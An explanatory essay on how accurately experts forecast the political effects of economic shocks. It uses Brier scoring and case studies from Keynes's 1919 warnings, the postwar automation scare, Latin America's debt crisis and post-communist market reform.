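# How well experts have predicted the political consequences of economic shocks

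## What a prediction of political consequences contains and how it is scored

Economic shocks are large, fairly sudden changes in trade, technology, credit or prices that reduce income or employment for some groups or regions. They often have political consequences, such as shifts in votes, the rise or collapse of parties, policy reversals and, occasionally, the fall of a regime. Economists, political scientists, intelligence agencies and political risk consultancies have long tried to predict these consequences. Their record is hard to judge, partly because each forecast makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong.

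For example, in July 2016, weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the economist Dani Rodrik wrote in *The surprising thing about the backlash against globalization* that the backlash "was predictable" but that its "decidedly right-wing tilt" was the bigger surprise. Backlash here means opposition to the policy, technology or elite that people blame for a shock. Anyone who had forecast a left-wing revolt against open markets was right that a backlash was coming but wrong about who would gain from it.

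### From a shock to a vote

Several things have to happen before a factory closure leads to a change of government. Some people lose income or work, and the losses fall on particular groups and places. The people affected blame someone, and a party or leader takes up their grievance. Institutions, above all electoral rules, then turn the grievance into seats, policy or (rarely) a change of regime.

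Economists are strongest at the beginning of this chain. Trade theory has long held that opening to imports hurts some groups, and anyone with a table of local employment by industry can work out which towns are most exposed. Predicting whom people will blame requires different knowledge. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Di Tella and Rodrik showed more than 6,000 Americans a mock newspaper article about a garment plant that was going to close, and randomly varied the cause: falling demand, labour-saving technology, bad management or a move abroad. A control group read about changes at a factory with no job losses. Respondents then chose whether the government should do nothing, pay the displaced workers or restrict imports.

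Every version of the story described the same job losses, but respondents reacted differently depending on the cause. Trade raised the demand for import protection two to three times as much as technology or falling demand did. Support was another six percentage points higher when the jobs went to Cambodia rather than France, an increase equal to more than half the baseline level of support. When managers were at fault, respondents wanted payments to workers and showed little extra interest in tariffs. Yet one estimate that Di Tella and Rodrik cite attributes only about 10% of the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost in the 2000s to Chinese competition, or nearly 20% with indirect effects. The number of jobs a cause destroys is therefore a poor guide to how angry people will be about it. However, the experiment recorded what paid online volunteers wanted minutes after reading a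 story, not how they voted.

A backlash can also occur without an economic loss, so a forecast based only on job losses can miss it. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik, 2020) describes Marco Tabellini's study of American cities between 1910 and 1930. Cities that received more immigrants had higher employment, even in the occupations where immigrants competed most, but they elected more conservative representatives.

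Party behavior matters just as much, and researchers know less about it. In Rodrik's framework, economic dislocation affects politics in four ways. It can change the economic policies voters want or sharpen their sense of who belongs to "us" and who to "them". It can also lead parties to change their platforms, or lead some of them, typically on the right, to promote cultural conflict so that economics matters less in elections. Rodrik found plenty of studies of voters but virtually no systematic work on the deliberate use of cultural conflict. In Poland in 2015, for example, a jump in the Swiss franc hurt households with franc mortgages. The nationalist party Law and Justice added to its platform a promise to shift the cost to the banks, and borrowers who had voted for the government were more likely than its other voters to defect to Law and Justice. A forecaster who knew the exact size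 of the mortgage losses would still have had to predict that the party would make that promise.

Under some electoral systems, a party can lose vote share and still gain seats. According to work by David Autor and colleagues that Rodrik reviews, competition from Chinese imports slightly lowered the Republican share of the vote in American congressional elections overall, but raised the number of Republicans elected because the party gained in competitive districts. A forecast that this competition would help Republicans would therefore have been wrong if scored on vote share and right if scored on seats.

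Expertise in trade or banking helps predict only the first steps from an economic shock to its political consequences. Predicting the rest requires knowing how people assign blame, what party leaders will try and how votes become seats, and few forecasters know all of this. Many scholars suspect that crises act as a catalyst in politics, but Frieden, Lake and colleagues (2017) note in *Economic Crisis and Political Change in the United States* that there is little agreement about the mechanism.

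### The six parts of a forecast

It helps to split each forecast into parts and mark them separately:

- Occurrence: does a political reaction happen at all?
- Direction: whom does it help and whom does it hurt (left or right, government or opposition, democracy or its enemies)?
- Size: how many votes, seats or policies change?
- Timing: when does it start?
- Place: which countries, regions or groups react?
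- Duration: how long does the change last?

It is fairly safe to predict that an economic shock will have some political effect, but hard to predict the direction of that effect. The review article *Political responses to economic shocks* (2019) concludes that losing a job or a large part of one's income has a significant and theoretically predictable, though often temporary, effect on attitudes, while the effect on votes is smaller and less well understood. People who suffer such a loss tend to want more redistribution, which helps the left. They also lose trust in institutions, which can push them toward populists or keep them at home on election day.

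Country-level evidence suggests a shift in the opposite direction. In *Electoral responses to economic crises*, Margalit and Solodoch examined 24 countries over more than half a century and found that voters turn against the governing party when a crisis breaks out, and that crises tend to favour the right. This may be compatible with a leftward shift among people who lose their jobs, since most voters keep their jobs in a crisis and can move right. But a forecaster who infers the national result from how unemployed workers vote can easily predict a shift in the wrong direction.

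Researchers also disagree about how long the political effects of a shock last. Johannes Lindvall found, according to the *Comparative Politics Newsletter* (2013), that the electoral advantage of right-of-centre parties after both the Great Depression and the Great Recession had largely eroded within three years. But Giuliano and Spilimbergo conclude, in a survey of research summarised by the UCLA Anderson Review, that shocks often change beliefs permanently, especially among people who live through them as young adults. The effects on elections and on a generation's outlook can fade at different speeds, so a forecaster has to specify which one is being predicted.

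A warning by the labour economist Richard Freeman shows why it helps to score a prediction in parts. In the years when China, India and the former Soviet bloc joined the world economy, he argued that the global workforce had doubled from 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion people. According to the World Economic Forum's *Economists might not have seen the backlash against globalization coming*, he added that unless the United States adjusted well, the next several decades would "risk turning much of the country against globalization". The warning looks very good on occurrence and place. It is less precise on timing, which it gives as a period of decades, and on size, which it gives as "much of the country". It doesn't say how long the backlash would last, and on direction it names the target of the anger but not the party that would benefit. The forecast is also conditional on the United States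 failing to adjust well, so scoring it requires a view on whether the country did.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters can fail to predict an event that happens (a miss) or predict one that doesn't (a false alarm). A fair test has to count both, because counting only misses rewards people who warn of everything.

It also needs a standard of comparison, usually the base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in comparable cases. Choosing comparable cases takes judgement. Rodrik cites a study of 20 developed countries since 1870 in which the far right gained after financial crises but not after ordinary recessions, so a base rate drawn from all downturns would be too low for a financial crisis and too high for an ordinary recession.

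Where a forecaster gives probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), devised for weather forecasts. In its common form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

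A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that governments fall within two years of a certain kind of crisis in 3 of 10 cases (an invented figure). An expert who always gives a 90% chance that the government will fall has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 in the three cases where it does and 0.9² = 0.81 in the other seven. The average is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Someone who knows nothing about the individual countries and always gives the base rate of 30% does much better, scoring 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and so does someone who always says 50%, who scores 0.25.

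If the base rate is *b* and a forecaster always says *q*, the score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)². The first term, 0.21 here, is the same whatever *q* is. The second is the penalty for differing from the base rate, which for the expert is 0.6² = 0.36. Brier's own example also had rain on 3 days out of 10, but he gave 0.42 for the constant 30% forecast because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score.

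Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. They could tell wetter days from drier ones but were overconfident. Someone who gives each of ten governments a 30% chance of falling is perfectly calibrated if three fall, but has no idea which three will. Philip Tetlock therefore also scored discrimination in his long study of political experts, which Collins reviews in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not.

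These methods don't work on a single forecast. If a 70% forecast is sound, the event should still fail to happen three times in ten, so one miss proves very little. Most older political forecasts also don't state a probability. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, reserves probability scores for forecasts that state probabilities and recommends sorting worded outlooks into categories such as yes and no. For most of the historical record, sorting each part of a prediction this way is the best check available, though it is cruder.

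### Three traps in judging old forecasts

People remember famous prophecies because they came true. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the forecasters who had been right with a bold forecast against the consensus were, over time, the worst of the group. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus was low, and credited a visit to a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. People who often make extreme forecasts will sometimes hit an extreme event and will miss the rest of the time. These were forecasts of economic numbers, but the same selection happens in politics,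 probably more strongly, since nobody publishes a quarterly ranking of political forecasters. Judging a forecaster therefore requires looking up everything they forecast, along with what others were forecasting at the time.

A vaguely worded forecast cannot be proved wrong. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts judged a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year to be "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65%, while a State Department official had read the phrase as much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the text, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. No attack came, so the judgement earns an excellent Brier score of 0.04 if the phrase meant 20%, but a very poor 0.64 if it meant 80%. Kent proposed fixed meanings, with "probable" standing for 75%, give or take about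 12 points, but colleagues whom he nicknamed the "poets" resisted and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Freeman's word "risk" has the same weakness, because a risk can be real even if the event never happens. Asking forecasters afterwards what they meant does not help much. Collins notes that many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had.

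The last difficulty is that a warning may prevent what it warns of. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of warnings of mass starvation, which helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called such predictions self-defeating. A government that takes a forecast of backlash seriously may pay compensation or slow down a reform, and the forecast then looks like a false alarm. Public odds can have similar effects on elections. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes supporters of an apparent winner staying at home and the trailing side mobilising, though it notes that researchers cannot yet separate the effect of market prices from that of other news.

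*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a case in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic wave is above one half, and distancing always stops the wave. A forecast above one half then prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it come, so no single number is correct. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that correct public forecasts can exist despite such feedback, but their fixed-point theorems require people's reactions to change continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated even when reactions jump. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could switch at random between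 just under and just over 50%. The wave would then come half the time, so the forecasts would be calibrated but useless.

Boeken and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to make the forecast conditional, predicting many cases of a disease without social distancing and few with it. Announcing such a forecast does not make it wrong, provided that the announcement affects the outcome only through the policy. But only one of the two conditions ever occurs, so half of the forecast goes unchecked. People whose alarm turned out to be false can also claim that their warning prevented the outcome. That claim deserves credit only when there is evidence that someone acted on the warning and that the action made a difference.

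### Forecasts and retrospective estimates

Much of what experts now know about shocks and politics comes from retrospective estimates, which measure afterwards how much a shock changed politics. Researchers typically compare voting in places that were heavily exposed to the shock with voting in places that were less exposed. A forecast, by contrast, is made before the event and can turn out true or false. According to *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), researchers in many fields, especially the social sciences, use statistical methods almost exclusively to test causal theories rather than to predict new cases.

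An estimate can be sound for its own period and still predict the next one poorly. Rodrik describes two studies of voting in nearly the same set of West European countries. The earlier one found that exposure to Chinese imports had a large effect on the shift to the right. The later one, which ran to 2016, found a small and statistically insignificant effect, but a large one when it used only data from before the financial crisis. After the crisis, the import shock had faded somewhat and austerity mattered more. Anyone who had used the pre-crisis estimate to predict later voting would have overestimated the political effect of trade.

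Claims that an event was predictable need the same care. In *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2018), Rodrik argues that economic history and theory gave ample reason to expect a backlash. That may well be right, but he made the argument two years after the Brexit vote, and it concerns what a reasonable person could have expected. His separate claim that he and some other economists had warned of the consequences can be checked against what they published in the 1990s and 2000s, including how specific they were about direction, size and timing.

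## 1919 to the 1990s: reparations, automation, debt crises and market reform

Old forecasts are the easiest to judge because we know what happened. Four from the twentieth century are especially useful because the forecasters explained how economic distress would affect politics, and later writers checked their predictions. The forecasts concern the peace terms of 1919, automation in American factories, the Latin American debt crisis and the return of markets to Eastern Europe after communism.

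### Keynes on the peace of 1919

The British economist John Maynard Keynes represented the Treasury at the Paris peace conference and resigned in June 1919 in protest at the terms for Germany. That December he published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, which is mostly about coal, iron, shipping and how much Germany could pay, but its most famous forecast is political. Keynes wrote that if the victors deliberately impoverished Central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp". He predicted that a final civil war between reaction and revolution would then follow before very long, and that it would be far worse than the war just ended and destroy the civilisation of his generation, whoever won.

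Keynes argued that before 1914 Europe's industrial population had lived on imported food and raw materials, paid for with manufactured goods. The war broke that system, and the treaty would prevent its repair by taking German coal, iron ore, merchant ships and foreign investments and by demanding reparations (payments to the victors for war damage) far beyond what Germany could earn. Living standards would sink, in places to starvation. Hunger would make some people listless but drive others to such despair that they might overturn what remained of social order. Keynes also explained whom people would blame, which economic forecasts usually don't do. Governments were printing money, inflation was ruining savers while enriching traders, and ministers were encouraging the public to hate the traders as "profiteers".

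Keynes was much less sure in other passages of the book. He saw few signs of sudden or dramatic developments. He thought revolution offered hungry people no prospect of improvement, and that a long, silent decline might lie ahead instead. He declined to predict where people would finally turn for escape. He considered the possibility that a reactionary military power would rise in Germany and try to dominate Europe, but described this as something the timid anticipated. He expected no general upheaval in Britain.

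Keynes's book came to look prophetic after Germany became a dictatorship in 1933 and invaded Poland in 1939. The French economist Étienne Mantoux thought it didn't deserve that reputation, and in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), written during the Second World War, he checked its economic forecasts. Keynes had expected Europe's iron output to fall, but in 1929 it was 10% above the record year of 1913. He had also expected German steel output to fall, but by 1927 it was 38% above its 1913 level within the same borders. He had thought that Germany could not export coal in the near future and remain an industrial country, but in 1926 its net exports were 35 million tons, twice the pre-war average. He had estimated that Germany could pay at most 2 billion marks a year, and Hitler later claimed to have spent about seven times that each year on rearmament.

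The rearmament figure is the weakest of these. Hitler spent the money inside Germany, under a dictatorship that controlled wages and imports, while reparations had to reach foreign governments in a form they could use. R. C. K. Ensor, who wrote the introduction to Mantoux's book, answered that Germany easily collected huge sums across currency frontiers from Western Europe after 1940. But Germany had an army in those countries. The output figures are harder to dismiss, though Germany's recovery in the later 1920s relied on foreign loans, and Mantoux accepted that the end of those loans probably made the German crisis worse after 1930. He also wrote with a purpose, since according to *Mantoux and the Economic Consequences of Mr Keynes* (2023), he saw the Second World War as a result of the harmful influence of Keynes's ideas.

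Keynes had already claimed four successful predictions in a letter to *The Times* in May 1921. Mantoux accepted two, the size of the reparations bill and Germany's win in the Upper Silesian plebiscite, but showed that the other two compared unlike figures. For example, Keynes's coal forecast of 100 million tons excluded what the mines themselves burned, while the 1920 figure he used to claim success included it.

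Keynes was more candid about his political forecast. In *A Revision of the Treaty*, Keynes (1922) conceded that the defeated peoples had been patient and that little had happened apart from pain and injury to individuals. Mantoux used this passage against him. Keynes explained that the Allies had made no serious attempt to collect reparations, so many of the predicted misfortunes had not occurred. This defence is partly sound. But Mantoux pointed out that the Allies did enforce the new frontiers and take the merchant fleet, and that the most alarming forecast Keynes had endorsed, the death of millions of Germans, rested on those losses and not on reparations.

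Mantoux added that the Nazi vote had risen as the Allies eased reparations, reaching 13.7 million in July 1932, the month the Allies abolished them. That proves little, because both happened during the Depression and nobody knows how Germans would have voted if the payments had continued.

A forecaster who gets an event right for the wrong reasons deserves credit for the event but much less trust next time. A single outcome can come true by luck, and the steps leading to it provide more tests. Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* implied at least a dozen checkable claims about the 1920s, and by 1929 most of those about production had failed. Catastrophe still came, but it followed a depression that began on the American stock market and that the book gave readers no reason to expect.

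Some of Keynes's reasoning held up, mostly the parts about politics, and his judgement of what people would tolerate proved better than his estimates of tonnage. He doubted that the peoples of Europe would hand over part of their daily output for a generation to meet foreign payments they did not regard as just, and he gave such payments "a very few years" at best. They continued with difficulty until 1931, so he was early but essentially right. He was also right that the inflation had not run its course, as the German hyperinflation of 1923 showed.

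Keynes's 1919 forecast was right that there would be a breakdown and that it would come in Central Europe; Britain did not break down. It was also surprisingly accurate about scale, since the second war was worse than the first. Keynes named both reaction and revolution but left open which would win. His "before very long" turned out to mean fourteen years to the dictatorship and twenty to the war, which is too vague to count for much, and he said nothing about duration. The larger problem is that the forecast depended on the treaty impoverishing Central Europe. Keynes's admirers have sometimes claimed both that it did, which leaves the production figures for 1929 to be explained, and that the Allies never really carried the treaty out, which would mean the forecast was never tested.

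### The American automation scare, 1949 to 1966

Keynes predicted a political outcome of the shock he wrote about, but the Americans who worried about automation after 1945 said much more about jobs than about what jobless people would do.

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener had recently founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He told Reuther that small, cheap computing machines would soon be able to run a car assembly line without workers, and that under the existing industrial order the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous. He guessed that the situation would become critical within ten to twenty years, but thought mass unemployment might arrive in as little as two if a war forced industry to replace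 workers called up for service.

Wiener's forecast is unusually well suited to scoring because it has dates and a condition, but it has little political content. He did not say whom displaced workers would vote for or whether they would riot. He urged Reuther to work out a policy, and offered to back the union whether it chose to take a share in making the machines, so that the profits went to labour, or to try to suppress the idea altogether.

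The second document, "The Triple Revolution", went further. It was a memorandum sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964 by a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and cybernation, their term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories expected cybernation to make output almost unlimited while needing less and less labour. Since most people got their income from a job, the economy would stop distributing what it produced, and a permanently poor and jobless class would grow up amid the abundance. They wrote that Black Americans were already suffering most. They asked for large public works and an adequate income for everyone as a right, and warned of serious social disorder if the government carried on as before.

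Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in the same year. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commissioners reported in February 1966 and rejected the idea of a cybernation revolution. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, but they saw no sharp break in the trend and expected none in the next decade. They blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s on demand, which had grown too slowly to absorb rising productivity and a growing workforce. In their view, technology helped to determine who lost their jobs, while demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

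This was also a forecast, and a politically reassuring one. The commissioners thought the government could handle the problem with ordinary tools, chiefly budget and monetary policy, plus better schooling and half a million public service jobs for people who had the most trouble finding work. The union members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

Unemployment then moved almost exactly as the commissioners' account implied. It averaged 5.2% in 1964, 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, the last year of Wiener's window. A recession pushed it up to 4.9% in 1970. Manufacturing employed about 14 million Americans when Wiener wrote and about 20 million in 1969. The Korean War partly tested his wartime condition. Unemployment fell to about 3% within two years of the United States entering the war in 1950, although the country called up far fewer workers than it would have for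 the kind of war Wiener probably had in mind.

The memorandum's warning of disorder is harder to judge. The later 1960s brought plenty of disorder, including riots in Los Angeles in 1965 and in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and Black unemployment stayed at roughly twice the white rate. But the riots peaked while national unemployment was close to its lowest level in fifteen years, and the grievances behind them had much more to do with policing, housing and discrimination than with computers. No sizable party campaigned against automation. George Wallace, who won 13.5% of the presidential vote in 1968, campaigned on race, crime and resentment of Washington, and many of his supporters were industrial workers with jobs.

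The demand for a guaranteed income came closer to success than might have been expected. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children, and the House of Representatives passed the bill in 1970 before it died in the Senate. The motive was welfare reform, since machines had not displaced workers on a mass scale. A forecaster who had expected automation to put a guaranteed income on the agenda would have been right that it would get there but wrong about the reason.

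Economists in the Kennedy administration had designed the tax cut of 1964 to raise demand, and Kennedy had proposed it a year before the memorandum. Spending on the Vietnam War then raised demand further, while the draft took young men out of the labour market. None of this was a response to Wiener or the signatories of 1964, so their warnings were not what averted the crisis. The episode shows that strong demand can absorb a great deal of automation, as the commission had argued, but not what happens when demand is weak or when the losses fall on a few places. Researchers who later studied industrial robots and voting compared regions, which can reveal local losses that a national unemployment rate can hide.

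Wiener and the 1964 signatories predicted mass unemployment that did not occur, so there was no political reaction to it whose direction, place or duration could be scored. Wiener's timing was also wrong, though he was at least willing to give one. The commissioners were right about the occurrence and cause of unemployment until 1970. But their ten-year window also included 1975, when an oil shock and a deep recession raised unemployment to 8.5% in a period of slower productivity growth. They were therefore right to doubt the cybernation revolution, but they did not foresee how badly demand management would go.

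### Debt and democracy in Latin America

In August 1982 Mexico told its creditors that it could not make its debt payments. Most of Latin America soon followed, and the region went through austerity, inflation and falling incomes for the rest of the decade. Several of its countries were about to become democracies or were new democracies whose militaries had only recently given up power.

Political scientists had good theoretical reasons to expect the debt crisis to bring down new democracies. Seymour Martin Lipset had argued in 1959 that a regime survives hard times on the loyalty it has built through years of good performance, and that a new democracy has had no time to build any. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell had concluded from the coups of the 1960s in Brazil and Argentina that governments need austerity and foreign capital at a certain stage of industrialisation.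 Organised workers resist, elected politicians give in to them, and officers and technocrats take over to impose the programme by force. The debt crisis seemed to create the conditions for such a takeover. In 1984 Samuel Huntington of Harvard concluded, partly because of poverty and political violence, that democracy had perhaps spread about as far in the world as it was going to.

Named and dated predictions of breakdown are rarer than the later literature suggests. Much of what people now call the conventional expectation survives only in the work of those who set out to refute it, and such accounts tend to make the losing side sound more confident than it was. Eboe Hutchful did commit to a view, writing early in the debt crisis about the authoritarian implications of economic reform in debtor countries. He later admitted, in *The Debt Crisis and its Implications for Democratization in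 Latin America*, that his argument had paid too little attention to the democratisation under way in the region. He still kept his conclusions, arguing that the debt burden had only grown: Third World debt had risen from $842 billion in 1982 to more than $1.2 trillion a few years later.

Democracy spread in South America during the debt crisis. Argentina returned to elected government in 1983, and Brazil and Uruguay in 1985. None of the new democracies fell to a military coup in the 1980s, although Argentina's faced several mutinies. *Crisis and Democracy in Latin America* (1991) calls the outcome paradoxical and a sharp challenge to established theory.

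In *The Political Impact of Economic Crisis in Latin America in the 1980s* (1991), the American political scientist Karen Remmer analysed 21 competitive elections held between 1982 and 1990. Crisis conditions reduced support for governing parties and caused large numbers of votes to shift between parties from one election to the next. They did not necessarily help extremists or weaken the agreement among political elites, which tends to collapse before a democracy falls. The age of the democracy, which theory had treated as crucial, mattered less than the structure of the party system. Latin American voters behaved much like voters in rich democracies, who routinely punish incumbents in bad times.

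People who can vote out a government have less reason to reject the political system. A later study by Remmer, *The Political Economy of Elections in Latin America, 1980–1991*, supports this from the economic side by tracking economic performance before and after elections in eight countries. Performance did move with the electoral calendar, but competitive elections improved leaders' ability to deal with economic problems, contrary to the usual view that Latin American politicians buy votes and wreck the budget.

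Remmer's sample of twenty-one elections is small and selective. It includes only countries that were holding competitive elections, so it would miss any democracy that an economic crisis had already destroyed or prevented from starting. The result therefore concerns how voters behave in crises that democracies survive, and testing whether democracies survive crises requires a different research design.

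For *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change* (1995), Mark Gasiorowski collected every change of regime in the 97 largest Third World countries from the 1950s to the late 1980s. He used event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. It estimates how likely a democracy that has lasted until a particular year is to break down under that year's conditions, so democracies that eventually broke down stay in the data until they do. Recessions made breakdown more likely throughout the period, but had no effect on whether dictatorships became democracies. Inflation held back democratisation from the 1950s to the early 1970s, but may have helped it along in the late 1980s. The inflation results therefore supported Remmer and Huntington, who had come to believe that democratisation worked differently in the 1980s, but the recession results did not.

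The two findings are probably compatible. Suppose that a democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down in a normal year and a 5% chance in a recession year (invented figures). Any statistical study with enough data would detect that difference. Yet the democracy would still have a 77% chance of surviving five straight years of recession, against 90% for five normal years. Someone who predicted breakdown in every such recession would be wrong about three times out of four, even though recessions do make breakdown more likely. Theorists of the early 1980s seem to have made roughly this mistake, recognizing that crises raise the risk but overlooking how low it is to begin with.

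Forecasters could have looked up how often past economic crises led to a change of regime. A Carnegie Endowment review of the research, prepared during the financial crisis (2009), cites a study of 93 economic crises by Minxin Pei and David Adesnik. It reports that the great majority of past crises did not lead to a change of regime, and that often the government did not change either. The survival of so many governments is also some evidence against the idea that voters reliably punish incumbents, although many of the crises in such a count happen under dictatorships, where voters have no say.

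The timing of political effects is harder to judge. Jørgen Møller and Alexander Schmotz applied the same statistical method to Europe between the wars and found that the previous year's economic performance did not predict the breakdown of democracies, while longer-term developments did. *Crisis and Democracy in Latin America* likewise separates the short-, medium- and long-term effects of the debt crisis, and describes the region's democracies as full of authoritarian features. If the damage is slow, a study that ends in 1990 may miss some of it. Peru and Venezuela had both suffered badly in the 1980s. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support in April 1992. Venezuela, an older democracy, had two failed coups that year, and in 1998 it elected Hugo Chávez, who had led the first. But most of the region's democracies survived the debt crisis and the decade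 after it.

The theorists correctly predicted a political reaction, but they expected coups, and instead governments lost elections. The crisis hurt incumbents on both the left and the right, which a forecaster with a theory about armies and workers was unlikely to guess. The theory could not identify which countries were at risk, because it focused on young democracies when the party system mattered more. The theorists made few forecasts of how large the reaction would be or how long it would last.

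### Market reform after communism

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski, a Polish-American political scientist who had studied Latin America and Eastern Europe together, extended a similar worry to the countries leaving communism. He argued that freeing prices, cutting subsidies and closing bad factories would cause unemployment and falling output before they brought growth. Living standards would follow a J-shaped curve, falling before they rose above their starting point. He compared this to a country having to cross a valley to reach higher hills.

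Market reform is politically risky in a democracy because voters suffer losses before they see gains. They have no guarantee that the government will stick to its programme long enough to deliver those gains, or that it will let voters keep them. Economists call this a time inconsistency problem. The losers also organise more easily, since a steelworker about to lose a job has a strong reason to march, while the gains from low inflation are spread thinly over everyone. If an election falls before the recovery, the losers will vote out the reformers and the new government will weaken the reforms. Przeworski expected reform to advance and retreat in spurts. Many advisers concluded that reforming governments needed protection from the public until the benefits appeared.

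By the mid-1990s, enough post-communist countries had enough data to test the forecast. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that the first half had come true. Growth across the region followed a J-curve, with output falling by an average of 17.7% in 1992 before gradually recovering. Voters punished reforming governments by removing them from office in Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania.

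The second half of the prediction failed. Joel Hellman, an American political scientist, checked the World Bank's yearly scores for how far each country had freed its prices, foreign trade and the entry of private firms. In those six countries, from 1989 to 1994, he found only two slight declines, in Bulgaria and Slovakia, each from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means fully free. The other countries' scores held or rose, whoever won. Some new governments went further than the old ones, including the socialists in Hungary and Lithuania, who imposed tough stabilisation programmes. The backlash did slow privatisation in Poland and Lithuania.

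Security in office did not help reform either. The countries that reformed most had changed their chief executives more than three times on average by the end of 1995, and the slowest reformers at most once. Poland, a model radical reformer, got through seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997. Nor did the boldest reformers suffer most:

| Group, by extent of reform | GDP in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
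|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. The intermediate reformers, which had only partly reformed, did worst on both counts. In Russia, a low intermediate reformer, the Gini coefficient doubled and the richest fifth's share of all income rose by 20 percentage points.

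Hellman's explanation is that half-finished reform makes a few people rich, and that these people, who wanted reform to start, then try to stop it from going further. If a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil low, the manager of a state firm can buy oil at the low price and sell it abroad at the world price. That profit disappears if the government frees the domestic price as well. Similarly, bankers who could borrow subsidised credit and lend it at market rates had an interest in keeping inflation high and banking rules weak, and local officials had an interest in keeping competitors out of their region.

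Their calculation is simple. Someone who earns a special profit *R* from a distortion, and who would get a share *s* of the gain *G* that the whole economy makes when the distortion goes, will support the next reform only if

$$sG > R$$

For example, a banker might make $100 million a year from cheap credit, while a reform that ended it would bring the country $5 billion, 1% of it to the banker (invented figures). The banker would gain $50 million but lose $100 million, and so would fight the reform. The losers from partial reform are the general public, who are hard to organise. Hellman in effect reversed the J-curve's assumption about which groups can organise. He also gave the opposite advice, that a reforming state needs protection from its early winners and that elections can help provide it.

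Hellman cautioned that these figures do not establish cause. The advanced reformers were mostly in Central Europe, near Western markets, while many of the slow reformers were in Central Asia. Geography and history may explain the free elections, the deep reforms and the mild recessions.

Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to deal with this by testing the two accounts against each other while controlling for initial income, war, trade with the European Union and foreign investment. *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev 2005) covered 25 post-communist countries up to 1999, with 210 country-year observations. If Przeworski was right, governments that answered to the average voter should have done worse, and high unemployment should have derailed reform.

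Neither happened. Slantchev's model predicts that an otherwise typical country would have inflation of about 55% as a democracy and over 110% as a dictatorship, and that its GDP per head would fall by just under 24% as a democracy and about 32% as a dictatorship. Higher unemployment was associated with lower inflation and better growth. Multiparty coalitions, which were expected to find painful decisions difficult, had lower inflation than single-party governments.

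Some of the results favour the J-curve. Governments that stayed longer in office did a little better, as Przeworski's side would expect, but the effect was strong only in dictatorships, where it matters least to the theory. In simulations with 20% unemployment, dictatorships controlled inflation somewhat better than democracies did. Slantchev discounts this result because the effect of unemployment on inflation in democracies was not statistically significant.

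Slantchev goes too far in concluding that the evidence is overwhelmingly on Hellman's side. He did not measure the influence of the early winners, which he thought close to impossible to quantify, so his test can count against Przeworski's claim that the losers would block reform without showing that Hellman's early winners held it back. He also judged reform by inflation and growth, which depend on much else besides policy. And unemployment may have been a sign of reform, since governments created it by closing bad factories, in which case it would tend to go with better results later. Hellman's reform scores and Slantchev's regressions do both support the narrower finding that the losers did not stop the reforms of the 1990s.

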